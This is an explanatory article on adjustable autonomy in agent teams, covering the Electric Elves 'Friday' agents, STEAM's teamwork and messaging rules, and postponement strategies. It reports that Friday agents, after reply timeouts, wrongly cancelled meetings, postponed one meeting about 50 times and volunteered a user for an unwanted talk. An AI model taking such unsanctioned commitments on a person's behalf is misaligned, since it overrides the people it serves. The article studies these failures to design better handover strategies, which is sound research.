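# How Agent Teams Buy Time for Human Decisions: Delays, Role Changes and Notice to Teammates

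## Why would an agent team need to buy time for a person?

A software agent is a program that pursues goals on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions. Some agents work in teams, where each one stands in for a person or handles part of a shared task. An agent sometimes faces a decision that a person would make better. Researchers use the term *adjustable autonomy* for an agent's ability to vary how much it decides for itself and how much it hands to others. Handing over a decision takes time because the person may be driving, in a meeting or ignoring their phone, and the rest of the team may be stuck until they answer. The agent can wait or guess, but it can also change the team's arrangements so that the team can manage longer without an answer. For example, it can postpone the activity, give a task to someone else, reorder the work or warn the others of a delay.

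In a research group, for example, each member might have an agent that watches the calendar and tells the other agents whether its user is coming to a meeting. Five minutes before a three o'clock meeting, one member is nowhere near the building, her agent has messaged her phone without getting a reply, and her colleagues are about to leave their desks. If the agent announces that she will attend and she doesn't, the others sit in a room waiting for her. If it announces that she won't attend and she then arrives on time, it has disrupted the meeting needlessly. If it says nothing, the others will gather anyway.

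*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) provides the standard vocabulary for this situation. The meeting is a *joint activity*, something a team does together that succeeds only if the members' parts fit. A *role* is the part one member is responsible for, and the agent's role here is to make sure that its user arrives on time. A *coordination constraint* links the roles. A meeting requires everyone to arrive at the same time, while other activities require a set order or a limit on the total cost of the parts. Scerri and colleagues write a problem of this kind as ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩, which stand for the agent, the joint activity, the role, the constraints, the decision, and the set of people or agents who can make that decision. In the example, d is whether the user will attend, and E contains the user and her agent.

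The agent can take two kinds of action. A *transfer of control* gives someone in E the right to make the decision, or takes it back. The agent has no guarantee of when an answer will arrive or how good it will be, and after sending an email it may not even know whether the person has read the question. A *coordination change*, written D, alters a constraint, for example by postponing the meeting, reassigning a role or pursuing the activity in an entirely different way.

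### Electric Elves and the Friday agents

The meeting example describes the daily work of a real system. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents that had run day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute since June 2000. Nine were personal agents, each serving one person. The others did shared jobs such as tracking visitors' flights and matching people to tasks. The researchers called each personal agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

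A Friday could reschedule a meeting, volunteer its user to give a research talk, order lunch and post the user's whereabouts on a web page. It located the user using their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals indoors and a GPS receiver outdoors. When someone looked unlikely to reach a meeting, Friday asked whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them, then passed the answer to the other Fridays, which told their own users. The Fridays kept one another informed using rules from STEAM, a general model of teamwork.

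Friday could put its question in a dialog box on the user's workstation or send it to a mobile phone or a Palm VII, a wireless handheld computer. The *response time*, the uncertain time a person takes to answer, depended heavily on the device. Scerri and colleagues put the average at five minutes for a workstation and an hour for a Palm. People took about two days to say whether they would give a talk at a research meeting.

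### The first design: learn when to ask

The designers first had each Friday learn its user's habits, an approach they borrowed from CAP, an earlier meeting-scheduling assistant. They used C4.5, an algorithm that turns past examples into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a recommendation. The tests covered factors such as the meeting's time and place, the number of attendees and the seniority of the most important one. Each Friday learned one tree for choosing an action, such as a five-minute delay or a report that the user would not attend, and another for deciding whether to take that action alone or consult the user. To collect training data from users, Friday proposed an action in a dialog box, and the user chose an action and indicated whether Friday should ask in situations like this.

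An agent that confirmed every decision would swamp its user with trivial requests, as Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, so agents had good reason to learn when to ask. In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) tried this method on five people's real schedules for two weeks and reported on two of the more experienced users. One user's agent stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user chose a different remedy nearly every time, the agent kept getting it wrong, and that user gave it no autonomy. Thirty data points across two people cannot establish much, but the second case shows where trouble would come from, because an agent without autonomy depends completely on getting replies.

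When a Friday agent had learned to leave a decision to its user, it asked and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Meanwhile, colleagues waited in the meeting room for a message that never came. The designers therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday took the action its first decision tree recommended.

The time limit helped, and autonomous action was sometimes just what a user needed. Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, in *Electric Elves*, a paper from 2000 with the same short title, report that Fridays correctly postponed meetings for users who were stuck driving to work and could not answer. But the limit had an awkward consequence. The decisions that reached it were the ones that Friday had learned to leave to its user, so an unanswered message gave Friday control of the cases in which it had least business deciding. Once the system ran around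 the clock, Scerri and colleagues recorded four failures:

- **A cancelled meeting with the director.** The Friday of Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, wrongly cancelled a meeting with the head of the division, because it had generalised too far from its training examples. The defect was that Friday took no account of what a mistake would cost. A tree that learns only which action is most likely to be right treats a wrong cancellation like any other error.
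- **A cancelled weekly meeting.** David Pynadath's Friday called off the whole group's research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something. Here the defect lay in the forced choice. A short postponement would have cost less and given Pynadath longer to reply.
- **A meeting postponed almost 50 times.** One Friday kept moving the same meeting by five minutes. It was applying its learned rule correctly each time, and the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else. The defect was a failure to plan ahead, since the delays added up to about four hours and a single long postponement would have spared the others dozens of notices.
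- **An unwilling speaker.** Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. It had asked him first, but he did not answer in time, and it fell back on a bad rule drawn from a few examples. As with the weekly meeting, the time limit pushed a poorly informed agent into a commitment when it could have sought more time.

Four incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and the people who reported them had both built and used the system. The incidents are still informative because each has an identifiable cause. Pynadath and colleagues had already suspected the first of these defects after one or two earlier wrong cancellations, and they noted that C4.5 does not weigh the costs of different errors. More data might have fixed some of these problems, since Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 could in theory have learned rules for all the special cases,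 though only from a very large number of examples. They also think the method could work well where response times and the cost of waiting hardly vary, because one fixed way of proceeding may then be right every time, but both did vary for meetings in a busy research group.

### Why "ask and wait" and "decide alone" both fail

Earlier work on adjustable autonomy mostly considered one agent and one user. Scerri and colleagues list several rules from that literature for when an agent should hand over a decision: when the expected benefit of asking is higher, when the agent is very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacks the ability to decide. These rules are sensible, and they all treat the handover as a single choice between the person and the agent. That is often tolerable with one user, because if she takes an hour to tell her agent what to order for lunch,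 only her own meal is delayed.

In a team, a delayed decision holds up other people. *Miscoordination cost* is what the team loses when it violates its coordination constraints, and *wait cost* is the part of that loss that builds up while the team waits for a needed decision. Wait cost grows faster for a large meeting than for a small one, and its growth speeds up the longer people sit in the room. An agent that asks and waits is relying on the answer to arrive before this cost grows too large, and it has no plan for what to do if the answer is late.

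An agent that decides alone avoids the wait but raises the other problem, *decision quality*. This is the expected value of a decision by a given person or agent, counting both the chance of an error and the harm it would do. Friday had only rough evidence of where its user was and little information about what she intended. For an unimportant meeting this hardly matters, because a wrong guess does little harm and the agent's decision is worth nearly as much as the user's. For an important meeting, Scerri and colleagues assume that the user's decision can be worth ten times as much as the agent's.

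The effect of a fixed time limit depends on where the user is. Scerri and colleagues assume that a user who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so at any moment. If workstation users take five minutes to reply on average, about 63% will answer within a five-minute limit. If Palm users take an hour on average, only about 8% will. The agent will therefore usually get the user's decision when she is in her office, but will nearly always decide without her when she is on the road. Extending the limit to suit the Palm would leave her colleagues waiting in the meeting room for most of an hour.

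### Strategies that include a postponement

The researchers therefore let the agent plan several moves in advance. A *transfer-of-control strategy* is a planned sequence of control transfers and coordination changes, which the agent carries out in order until whoever holds control makes the decision. If the decision comes early, the agent skips the remaining steps.

Each strategy is written as a string of letters. H means that the agent gives control to the human user, A means that the agent decides, and D is a coordination change. Scerri and colleagues also write e for any decision-maker, so eA covers HA. A number in brackets sets a time limit, so H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". The decision-tree design, with its time limit, followed this strategy whenever Friday had learned to ask. Without a number, as in HA, each step is assumed to happen at the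 best possible moment. The two simple options are the one-letter strategies H, in which the agent asks and waits forever, and A, in which it decides at once. Longer strings can begin with A. In ADH, the agent first tries to decide for itself, perhaps while its processor is busy with more urgent work, then postpones the activity, and finally turns to the user.

HDA is the most important pattern for buying time. Chalupsky and colleagues give a timetable for its first two steps, which runs as follows for the three o'clock meeting.

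1. **H, at 2:55.** The user has not arrived, so Friday asks her what to do. If she answers, Friday passes her decision on and the strategy ends. At 3:00 there is still no reply, and Friday keeps waiting.
2. **D, at 3:05.** She has neither answered nor appeared. Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes and informs the other Fridays. The attendees are now ten minutes early for a meeting at 3:15, when a moment before they were five minutes into one that had not started, and they can go and do something else. The user keeps control and can still reply.
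3. **A, at 3:15.** If there is still no answer, Friday takes control back and announces whether she will attend.

Waiting from 3:05 to 3:15 may bring Friday a reply from the user. It may also improve the agent's own information, for instance if the positioning receiver shows her coming up the road. How much the delay helps again depends on the device. On the same assumption about response times, a user on a Palm has a 15% chance of answering by 3:05 and a 28% chance by 3:15. That is a real improvement, but in most such cases the agent still decides alone.

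Delay also burdens the team. *Change cost* is the harm done by a coordination change, such as the disruption to everyone's calendar, and it varies a great deal. Moving an informal chat between colleagues is far less disruptive than rescheduling a full lecture room at five o'clock on a Friday, and a third postponement annoys people more than the first. For the auctions that chose a speaker for the weekly research meeting, Scerri and colleagues judged that moving the meeting to allow more time for bids had too high a change cost to be useful. They also count cancelling a meeting as a coordination change, so in three of the four failures the harm came from a change to the team's arrangements that was too drastic or too often repeated. Adding a D to every strategy would not have prevented them. An agent has to work out when changing the team's arrangements would do less harm than a poor decision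 or idle teammates.

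## What does STEAM do when a team member cannot deliver on time?

An agent's mildest response to a likely delay is to tell its teammates. The Fridays' rules for this came from STEAM, short for "a Shell for Teamwork", which Milind Tambe built a few years earlier for simulated helicopter pilots in a military training system. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) lists nine ways in which his first pilot teams broke down during demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In several of them, pilots waited for something that would never come. In one case, a company of attack helicopters halted while a scout flew ahead to inspect the battle position. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Another time, the orders named no scout, and the company still waited. A commander once broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the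 company at the battle position.

These pilots did have plans for coordinating, such as an instruction for a scout to report back after inspecting the position. But the designers had written each plan for a situation they foresaw, and they discovered the situations they had missed only when a team encountered one. STEAM replaced the special-purpose plans with 283 general rules about when members must inform one another, when one member's failure matters to the whole team, and who may step in.

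### The duty to pass on bad news

The rules rest on a theory of joint commitment by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) introduces the theory with an example of two drivers. Driver A is leading driver B home, and each intends to play his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know the way, he can no longer intend to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Even if both drivers are considerate, when B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and carry on without him. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

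A joint commitment closes these gaps. In the version that STEAM uses, a team has a joint commitment to a goal p when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true. *Mutual belief* means that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, each member holds p as a *weak goal*. This means that the member either is still pursuing p, or has privately discovered that p is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and has taken on the goal of making that discovery mutually believed.

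A goal becomes irrelevant when the reason for pursuing it disappears. The weak goal is the important part of the definition, because it lets a member who discovers that p is unachievable stop working on p but gives that member a new commitment to tell the others. In the meeting example, p is "we all meet at three o'clock". Once Friday knows that its user can't arrive by three, p is unachievable, and Friday must tell the others.

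The other members, in turn, must keep pursuing p until the team settles its status, even if they suspect that a partner has given up. Levesque and colleagues defend this apparently wasteful persistence by arguing that each member can count on a partner to say when the effort has become futile, and that a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would fall apart. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe the arrangement as a bargain in which members accept some overhead in return for sharing the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

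Under this bargain, colleagues who hear nothing from Friday can assume that the three o'clock meeting stands, so they will go to it. But the theory's condition for speaking is too strict for an agent whose user might be late. A member must speak when it believes that the goal has become unachievable, and at 2:55 Friday doesn't believe that, since its user may still arrive on time.

STEAM puts joint commitment into practice by giving agents *team operators*, which are plans that belong to the whole team, as well as plans for their own actions. Before a team operator begins, the leader broadcasts a request and the other members confirm in turn. The team is committed only once all have confirmed, and the leader repeats the request if confirmations don't arrive within a time limit. Each agent keeps its own copy of what the team mutually believes. It can end a team operator only by updating that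 copy, which normally means telling the others, so the commander could not have flown home unannounced under this rule.

### What STEAM borrows from SharedPlans

A commitment to a broad goal leaves open how the team will pursue it and who will do each part. For this, STEAM draws on SharedPlans, a different theory of teamwork. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) explains the theory with an example in which Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes a lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, as long as they don't both want the same pan at the same time. For the dessert, they must agree on a method. They may start cooking before they have settled everything, so their plan is partial for much of the evening.

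STEAM builds up a team's commitments in a similar way. Everyone must commit to a step that involves the whole team. If a step involves only a subteam, that subteam commits, and the others keep track of whether it still intends to do its part, without needing to follow its plan in detail. Tambe also took from SharedPlans the way to handle a task that nobody has yet agreed to do. The whole team becomes responsible for finding someone to do it, and any member may volunteer or propose a teammate.

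SharedPlans also influenced what STEAM's messages contain. In that theory, members communicate because they intend that their teammates succeed, and they work out which information would help. Tambe judged this reasoning too laborious and kept the simpler duty to report the end of a joint activity, but he let designers declare what information the next task will need. A pilot who spots a tank on the route broadcasts that the flight plan is cancelled and adds the tank's position and direction, which the others need to steer around it. A late attendee would similarly give an estimated time of arrival, since colleagues can do little if they know only that she is late.

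### When a message is worth sending

Taken literally, joint commitment obliges an agent to work towards mutual belief whatever the consequences, even when a radio message would reveal a helicopter's position. *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (Tambe, 1996) describes a forerunner of STEAM that imposed this obligation only when meeting it would help the team more than harm it. An agent could also look for a less harmful way to communicate, even flying over to deliver the news in person. In a typical run, communication made up about 2% of an agent's operators. Tambe projected that it would have been about 25% if the agent had announced the end of every joint activity. Agents that receive fewer messages must observe more, and about 8% of the operators were used to work out what others were doing.

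STEAM expresses the condition as a calculation. Suppose an agent learns that a joint activity is over, either because the team has achieved it or because it can't succeed. Let B be the value to the team of ending the activity in good order, τ the probability that the teammates don't already know it is over, Cmt the cost of miscoordination if they don't, and Cc the cost of a message.

- If the agent sends the message, and the message gets through, the team receives B − Cc.
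- If the agent stays silent, the team receives B with probability 1 − τ and B − Cmt with probability τ. The expected value is B − τ × Cmt.

B appears on both sides and drops out, so the agent should send the message when

**τ × Cmt > Cc.**

In clear weather, Tambe's pilots don't report passing a waypoint, because their teammates can see it too and little harm follows if someone misses it. They do report an enemy tank, even though their teammates have probably seen it as well, because missing it would do much more harm.

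Suppose Friday knows its user will miss the three o'clock start. It estimates a 0.8 chance that the user's colleagues don't know, a miscoordination cost of 30 and a message cost of 2, in whatever units the team uses. Silence has an expected cost of 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is more than 2, so Friday should send the message. It should do so even if it is fairly sure they already know, because sending has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that they don't know exceeds 2/30, or about 7%.

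#### News that may be wrong

A more typical Friday has only a suspicion. STEAM therefore adds δ, the probability that an event really does put an end to the joint activity, and a *nuisance cost*, Cn, which the team pays if it abandons an activity because of a false alarm. An announcement now has an expected value of B − Cc − (1 − δ) × Cn. Silence does harm only if the activity is really over and the teammates don't know it, so its expected value is B − δ × τ × Cmt. The agent should make the announcement when

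**δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn.**

Suppose the chance of real lateness is 0.2 and the nuisance cost is 20, with the other figures unchanged. The left side is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 and the right side is 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 18, so Friday should not announce that the three o'clock start is off. With these costs, the announcement is worthwhile only if the chance of lateness is above 0.5.

But saying nothing still has an expected cost of 4.8. For such cases, STEAM has a weaker message, called a *threat*, which tells teammates that the joint activity is at risk but does not end it. Tambe sets its nuisance cost at zero because nobody abandons anything, but assumes that it benefits the team somewhat less than a definite announcement. If the benefit is 1 unit smaller, the three options compare as follows.

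| Friday's action | Loss if she is late | Loss if she is on time | Expected loss at a 20% chance of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 24 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Announce that the three o'clock start is off | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Warn that the start is at risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On these figures, Friday should stay silent when the chance of lateness is below 12.5%, send a warning between 12.5% and 95%, and make a definite announcement only above 95%. The range for warnings is wide because their cost is so low. If a warning were worth 5 units less than an announcement instead of 1, its cost would rise to 7, and silence would be the best choice at a 20% chance of lateness. Assuming zero nuisance also looks optimistic for human recipients, who may stop reading warnings if most are false alarms.

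STEAM uses the values low, medium and high instead of numbers like these. Under one of its rules, a high miscoordination cost and a low chance that teammates don't know a fact give an agent a medium reason to tell them, which outweighs a low message cost. The designers supply the costs, and the agent estimates whether teammates know the fact by assuming that those in the same place can see what it sees. It sets δ to 1 if the fact matches a condition that the designers have listed as ending the activity, and otherwise estimates δ from how much the team depends on the role in question.

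Rough estimates may be good enough for deciding whether to radio a waypoint, but they are less suited to judging whether a particular person will be late, which depends on her habits and whereabouts. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (2019) still uses the same basic comparison, treating team performance as a trade-off between the burden of communicating and the value of the information.

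### Warning the team or moving the meeting

A warning informs teammates but doesn't change the coordination constraint. After Friday's message, everyone is still due at three. A colleague can bring some work along, prepare to reorder the agenda or think about who might stand in, but she can't safely arrive at 3:10 because she doesn't know what the others will do. If half the group comes late because of the warning and the other half comes on time, the message has caused the problem it was meant to prevent.

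A coordination change, such as moving the meeting to 3:15, lowers the wait cost by giving everyone the same new time to plan around. A warning alone can't lower it. But a coordination change is also more disruptive. If the user walks in at 2:59, the postponement has already taken a quarter of an hour from her colleagues and perhaps made them miss their next appointment, while a warning would have taken only a few seconds to read.

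The two actions are easy to confuse because both reach teammates as messages. In an example from Scerri and colleagues, an agent tells its teammates that a joint action will be delayed. They count this as a D because it changes the team's agreed timing. Telling teammates "She may be late" would not count, since the agreed time still stands.

STEAM handles warnings much better than postponements. An agent can announce that the meeting at three is unachievable, which ends that commitment, but the team must then commit to a 3:15 meeting as a new joint activity. STEAM has no general method for choosing the new time. When an activity fails for a reason specific to its setting, STEAM starts a joint repair effort that relies on rules designers have written for that setting. Its general remedy is to find someone else for the role.

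### Finding a substitute

Before looking for a substitute, a team has to know whether it needs one. Designers describe how a joint activity depends on its roles by combining three relations:

- **AND.** The activity succeeds only if every role succeeds. The helicopter company's wait at the holding point is of this kind, since it needs both a scout to inspect the battle position and a group to wait for the report.
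- **OR.** The activity succeeds if at least one role succeeds. An attack can continue as long as some helicopter still has ammunition.
- **Role dependency.** One member can perform its role only if another performs theirs. A helicopter that flies in formation by following the leader depends on the leader.

Suppose a project review needs a speaker and at least one of two examiners, a structure written as (examiner 1 OR examiner 2) AND speaker. If one examiner is stuck in traffic, the review can go ahead and Friday has no reason to postpone it, but it can't go ahead without the speaker. Tambe calls the speaker's absence a *critical role failure*, meaning that the failure of a single role makes the whole activity unachievable. This can happen when any role in an AND fails, or in an OR if all the members depend on one of them, as a formation depends on its lead helicopter.

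An agent has several ways to infer that a role has failed. It may see a helicopter crash, receive a message from the member concerned, notice that nobody holds the role or find that every member of a subteam is out of action. It may also have to interpret a teammate's behaviour, which is much harder. Tambe's simulated soccer players often could not tell that a teammate's pass had failed, so they could make little use of the rules for monitoring and repair. Lateness is similarly hard to recognise, because someone who is ten minutes away looks much like someone who isn't coming.

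Once the agents have identified a critical role failure, they carry out a repair in four steps:

1. **Find candidates.** Each agent compares its own abilities, and those of its teammates, with what the role requires. The member whose failure caused the problem is not eligible.
2. **Rule out anyone the team can't spare.** A candidate drops out if its existing duties are already critical, for instance because it holds a role in another AND or because all the other members depend on it.
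3. **Announce the substitution.** An agent volunteers, or a leader volunteers its subteam, and informs the whole team.
4. **Drop conflicting duties.** The substitute gives up any old roles that clash with the new one. The check in step 2 has already established that the team can manage without them.

The repair is also a joint activity, so the agents must keep one another informed about it, including when no substitute exists.

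Tambe's 1996 paper describes a case in which a substitute saves a team from waiting for a lost member. In a company of five helicopters, Cheetah41 to Cheetah45, Cheetah41 is both commander and scout, and Cheetah43 is the only other helicopter that can scout. Cheetah41 crashes on its way to the battle position. The other agents infer that the scouting can't succeed as planned, Cheetah43 announces that it will take over, and the company resumes its wait with Cheetah43 as scout. Cheetah42, next in the chain of command, becomes commander. In the earlier system, the company would have kept waiting for Cheetah41.

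If Cheetah43 had been unable to scout, the repair would have failed. When a repair fails, STEAM declares a *complete failure*, which for the helicopters means the whole company returns to base. That is better than waiting forever, but it abandons the mission. The company loses nothing by giving up on a scout that has crashed, but if the scout is only delayed, waiting another ten minutes might save the mission.

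The project review presents the same choice. If a co-author can give the talk, the review can start at three without a postponement, and the team no longer needs to know when the original speaker will arrive, which is the answer Friday was waiting for. If the only co-author is running an experiment that can't be left unattended, step 2 rules her out. STEAM's general rules then lead the team to cancel the review, although postponing it would keep both the review and the original speaker. Even when a co-author is free, the team might prefer to wait a quarter of an hour for a much better talk. Under the repair procedure, the team checks only whether a candidate has the required abilities and can be spared, so it doesn't compare a substitute with a postponement.

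In the original STEAM, an agent was free to take over a critical role at once if it was able to fill the role and had no critical duties elsewhere. The speaker auctions in the Electric Elves also took willingness and other factors into account. Later researchers let a team suspend the allocation of a role while a person decided.

### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe tested the message rule by comparing three kinds of helicopter team with identical costs. *Balanced* agents applied the rule in full. *Cautious* agents always communicated. *Reckless* agents sent a message only if the miscoordination cost was high, regardless of how likely their teammates were to lack the information.

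In the first test, teams of four carried out an attack mission under six sets of conditions. Three variations on the normal mission gave the agents less reason to communicate. In one, all members shared some radio channels and so overheard orders meant for the commander. In another, sending messages carried a higher penalty, and in the third, attacking simultaneously mattered less. Two other variations gave the agents more reason to communicate, one by reducing visibility and the other by letting them halt along the way.

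The balanced team completed the mission under all six conditions and adapted its messages to each. In poor visibility, for example, its pilots began to report waypoints they had not mentioned before. The cautious team also completed every mission, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed each time. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that teammates were very unlikely to know the contents of, but whose miscoordination cost was only medium. With shared radio channels, it reached the battle position but got stranded there because nobody sent other necessary messages.

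The reckless team's failure shows why the rule multiplies the probability of a misunderstanding by the harm it would do. A moderately harmful misunderstanding is worth preventing if it is nearly certain to happen, but an agent that considers only the size of the harm will overlook it.

In further tests with teams of different sizes, cautious teams still sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as balanced teams. This was true in the attack mission and in a second mission, in which armed helicopters escorted transports to a landing zone. The cautious simulation could not keep up with real time beyond six agents in the first mission and seven in the second. Those limits reflect the single workstation that ran each team, so they matter less today than the difference in the number of messages, which still take up attention if people have to read them.

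In the escort mission, the reckless team succeeded with just one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent, so the balanced team had evidently been communicating more than it needed to. Tambe then changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point. The balanced team coped, but the reckless team did not. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the problem of a late colleague, and it suggests that sparse communication can work well while everyone is punctual but fail as soon as someone is late.

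The evidence is limited because Tambe designed both the system and the tests, reported message counts for particular scenarios and did not estimate how much results varied between runs. However, the pilot teams took part in about ten larger military exercises, where expert human pilots set the missions and judged the teams' performance favourably. No test involved an agent waiting for a person's decision.

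### How close were STEAM's messages to the best possible?

A team that always talks and a team that hardly talks are both easy to beat, so beating them doesn't show that STEAM's rule is good. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, compared the rule with the best messages a team could send. To do this, they used a mathematical model of a team that communicates, which they named COM-MTDP after the paper's title. It extends the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, to several agents who see different things and can talk to one another.

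They write a problem of this kind as ⟨S, A, Σ, P, Ω, O, B, R⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, A the agents' actions, Σ their possible messages, Ω their possible observations and B their possible beliefs. P gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and O gives the probability of each observation. R is the reward, which all members share, minus a penalty for any messages. At each step the agents observe the world, exchange messages, update their beliefs and then act. A message changes only beliefs, so it is worth sending only if it leads someone to act differently. A warning is a message in Σ, while a change to the schedule is more naturally an action in A.

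The model also shows why a simple rule is attractive. If agents can send messages without penalty, telling one another everything they observe is an optimal strategy, and planning for the team is no harder than planning for a single agent. If messages carry a penalty and no agent can see the whole situation, finding the best plan is NEXP-complete. The computing time can grow exponentially or faster with the size of the problem, so an exact solution is practical only for small cases.

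Pynadath and Tambe therefore also derived a *locally optimal* rule. When an agent first learns that the team has achieved a goal, it compares the expected reward of reporting this immediately with that of never reporting it, and sends the message if reporting is at least as good. STEAM's inequality is a rough version of this comparison. It uses a single number for the chance that teammates don't know, instead of a calculation over every situation they might be in, and a single number for the cost of miscoordination, instead of a calculation of what would happen next.

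#### The two-helicopter test

In the test, an armed escort helicopter and a transport helicopter fly along a line to the same destination. An enemy radar stands at a random point on the way. The escort can destroy the radar, but the transport has to fly very low to avoid detection, which halves its speed. Once the transport knows that the radar is gone, it can climb and fly at full speed. The team earns a reward for every time step that each helicopter spends at the destination, so it benefits from arriving early. The only decision is whether the escort should tell the transport that it has destroyed the radar.

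Pynadath and Tambe varied the message cost and *observability* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Observability governs how likely the transport is to notice the radar's destruction for itself. For each of the 121 combinations, they calculated the expected reward under several policies. Under one, taken from Nick Jennings's earlier teamwork system, an agent always reports that the team has achieved a goal. Under another, it stays silent throughout. They tested STEAM with a low and a medium miscoordination cost. The table shows how much expected reward each policy lost compared with the locally optimal rule, on a scale where the highest message cost is 1.

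| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low miscoordination cost | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium miscoordination cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting and never reporting did about equally badly on average. Always reporting did worst when messages carried a large penalty and the transport would probably see the explosion anyway, while never reporting did worst when the penalty was small and the transport would probably see nothing. STEAM generally matched the better of the two, which reduced the average loss by about half with the medium setting and by about 60% with the low one.

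STEAM's remaining losses came from its inflexibility, since for any given combination of message cost and observability it either always sent the message or never did. The locally optimal rule also depended on the transport's position. Even a high-cost message was worth sending when the transport still had far to fly, because it would save many slow steps, but the same message was worth little near the destination. News that a colleague will be late to a meeting loses value in a similar way, since people can rearrange their afternoon at 2:30 but most are already on their way to the room by 2:59.

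Tambe had earlier noticed the balanced team's surplus messages in the escort mission but treated them as an isolated case. When Pynadath and Tambe recreated those conditions, they found that STEAM tended to send too many messages whenever observability was low and messages carried a high penalty.

The locally optimal rule also had a weakness, because it gave the escort only one chance to speak. Pynadath and Tambe searched all possible policies for the best one overall. Under that policy, when observability was high, the escort waited one step after destroying the radar and watched the transport. It said nothing if the transport sped up, since the transport had evidently seen the explosion, and sent the message if the transport was still flying low. The gain over the locally optimal rule was small, averaging 0.011 and never exceeding 0.120, and the search took more than 150 minutes, while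 the local rule needed less than five seconds. But an agent could sometimes copy the tactic with little computation by checking whether colleagues have already reacted to a delay before it interrupts them.

This comparison is more rigorous than the earlier experiments, but it covers only one message in a very small world. Pynadath and Tambe expect the policies to rank the same way when a team has many such decisions to make, though they didn't test this. They also gave STEAM settings that tracked the true message cost and observability, which a deployed agent would have to estimate. They assumed that every message arrives immediately and that its recipient understands it. Their framework could represent delays, but the test left them out. The chance that colleagues will read a warning in time may matter as much as the chance that they already know, if they may not look at their phones for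 an hour.

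## How is the value of a postponement calculated?

STEAM's message rule can be used to value a warning but not a postponement, such as a move from three o'clock to 3:15. Scerri and colleagues value postponements by calculating the *expected utility* of each strategy, which is its average net benefit to the team over all the ways events might turn out. An agent can then compare a strategy that includes a postponement with one that doesn't.

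The calculation requires estimates of how good each decision-maker's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, what the team loses while it waits, and what it gains and loses by changing its coordination. These estimates must all be in the same units, so someone has to judge how many minutes of idle colleagues are as bad as one wrong cancellation.

### The four estimates

**Decision quality.** Q(t) is the quality of a decision made at time t. Suppose a correct announcement about the user's attendance is worth 60 to the team and a wrong one is worth −60. If the user always knows whether she is coming, her decision is worth 60. If Friday is right three times out of four, its decision is worth 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 60 = 30. For a more important meeting, where a wrong announcement is worth −180, Friday's decision is worth 0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 180 = 0. Any time that colleagues waste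 because of a wrong announcement counts toward decision quality, not wait cost, which covers only the period before a decision.

Quality can change with time, since Friday may get more information about where its user is. Scerri and colleagues hold it constant in their worked version of the model, which they consider reasonable for fixed facts and preferences but less accurate when new information keeps arriving. The Electric Elves software also treated any user reply as correct.

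**Response time.** P(t) describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment after Friday asks. The area under its curve up to a given time is the chance of an answer by then. P(t) is *memoryless* under the assumption that a user who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to do so at any moment. Scerri and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation for people who move around a lot.

Email reply times don't follow this pattern. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, measured reply times among about two million Yahoo Mail users. Half the replies came within 47 minutes and the most common delay was two minutes, but the average was 1,157 minutes because a few replies took extremely long. A memoryless distribution with that average would have a median of about 800 minutes. These figures include only messages that received a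 reply, so they don't measure how often people never answer.

The assumption could still hold for a particular user in a particular place, because a mixture of people, each memoryless but some fast and some slow, would also produce many quick replies and a long tail. But the mismatch matters if Friday has no information about where its user is. Suppose she is equally likely to be at her workstation, where she takes five minutes on average to reply, or out with her Palm, where she takes an hour. When Friday first asks, she has a 36% chance of answering within five minutes. After ten minutes of silence, the chance for the next five is only 16%, because she is now more likely to be out. An agent that ignored this would overestimate the value of a postponement.

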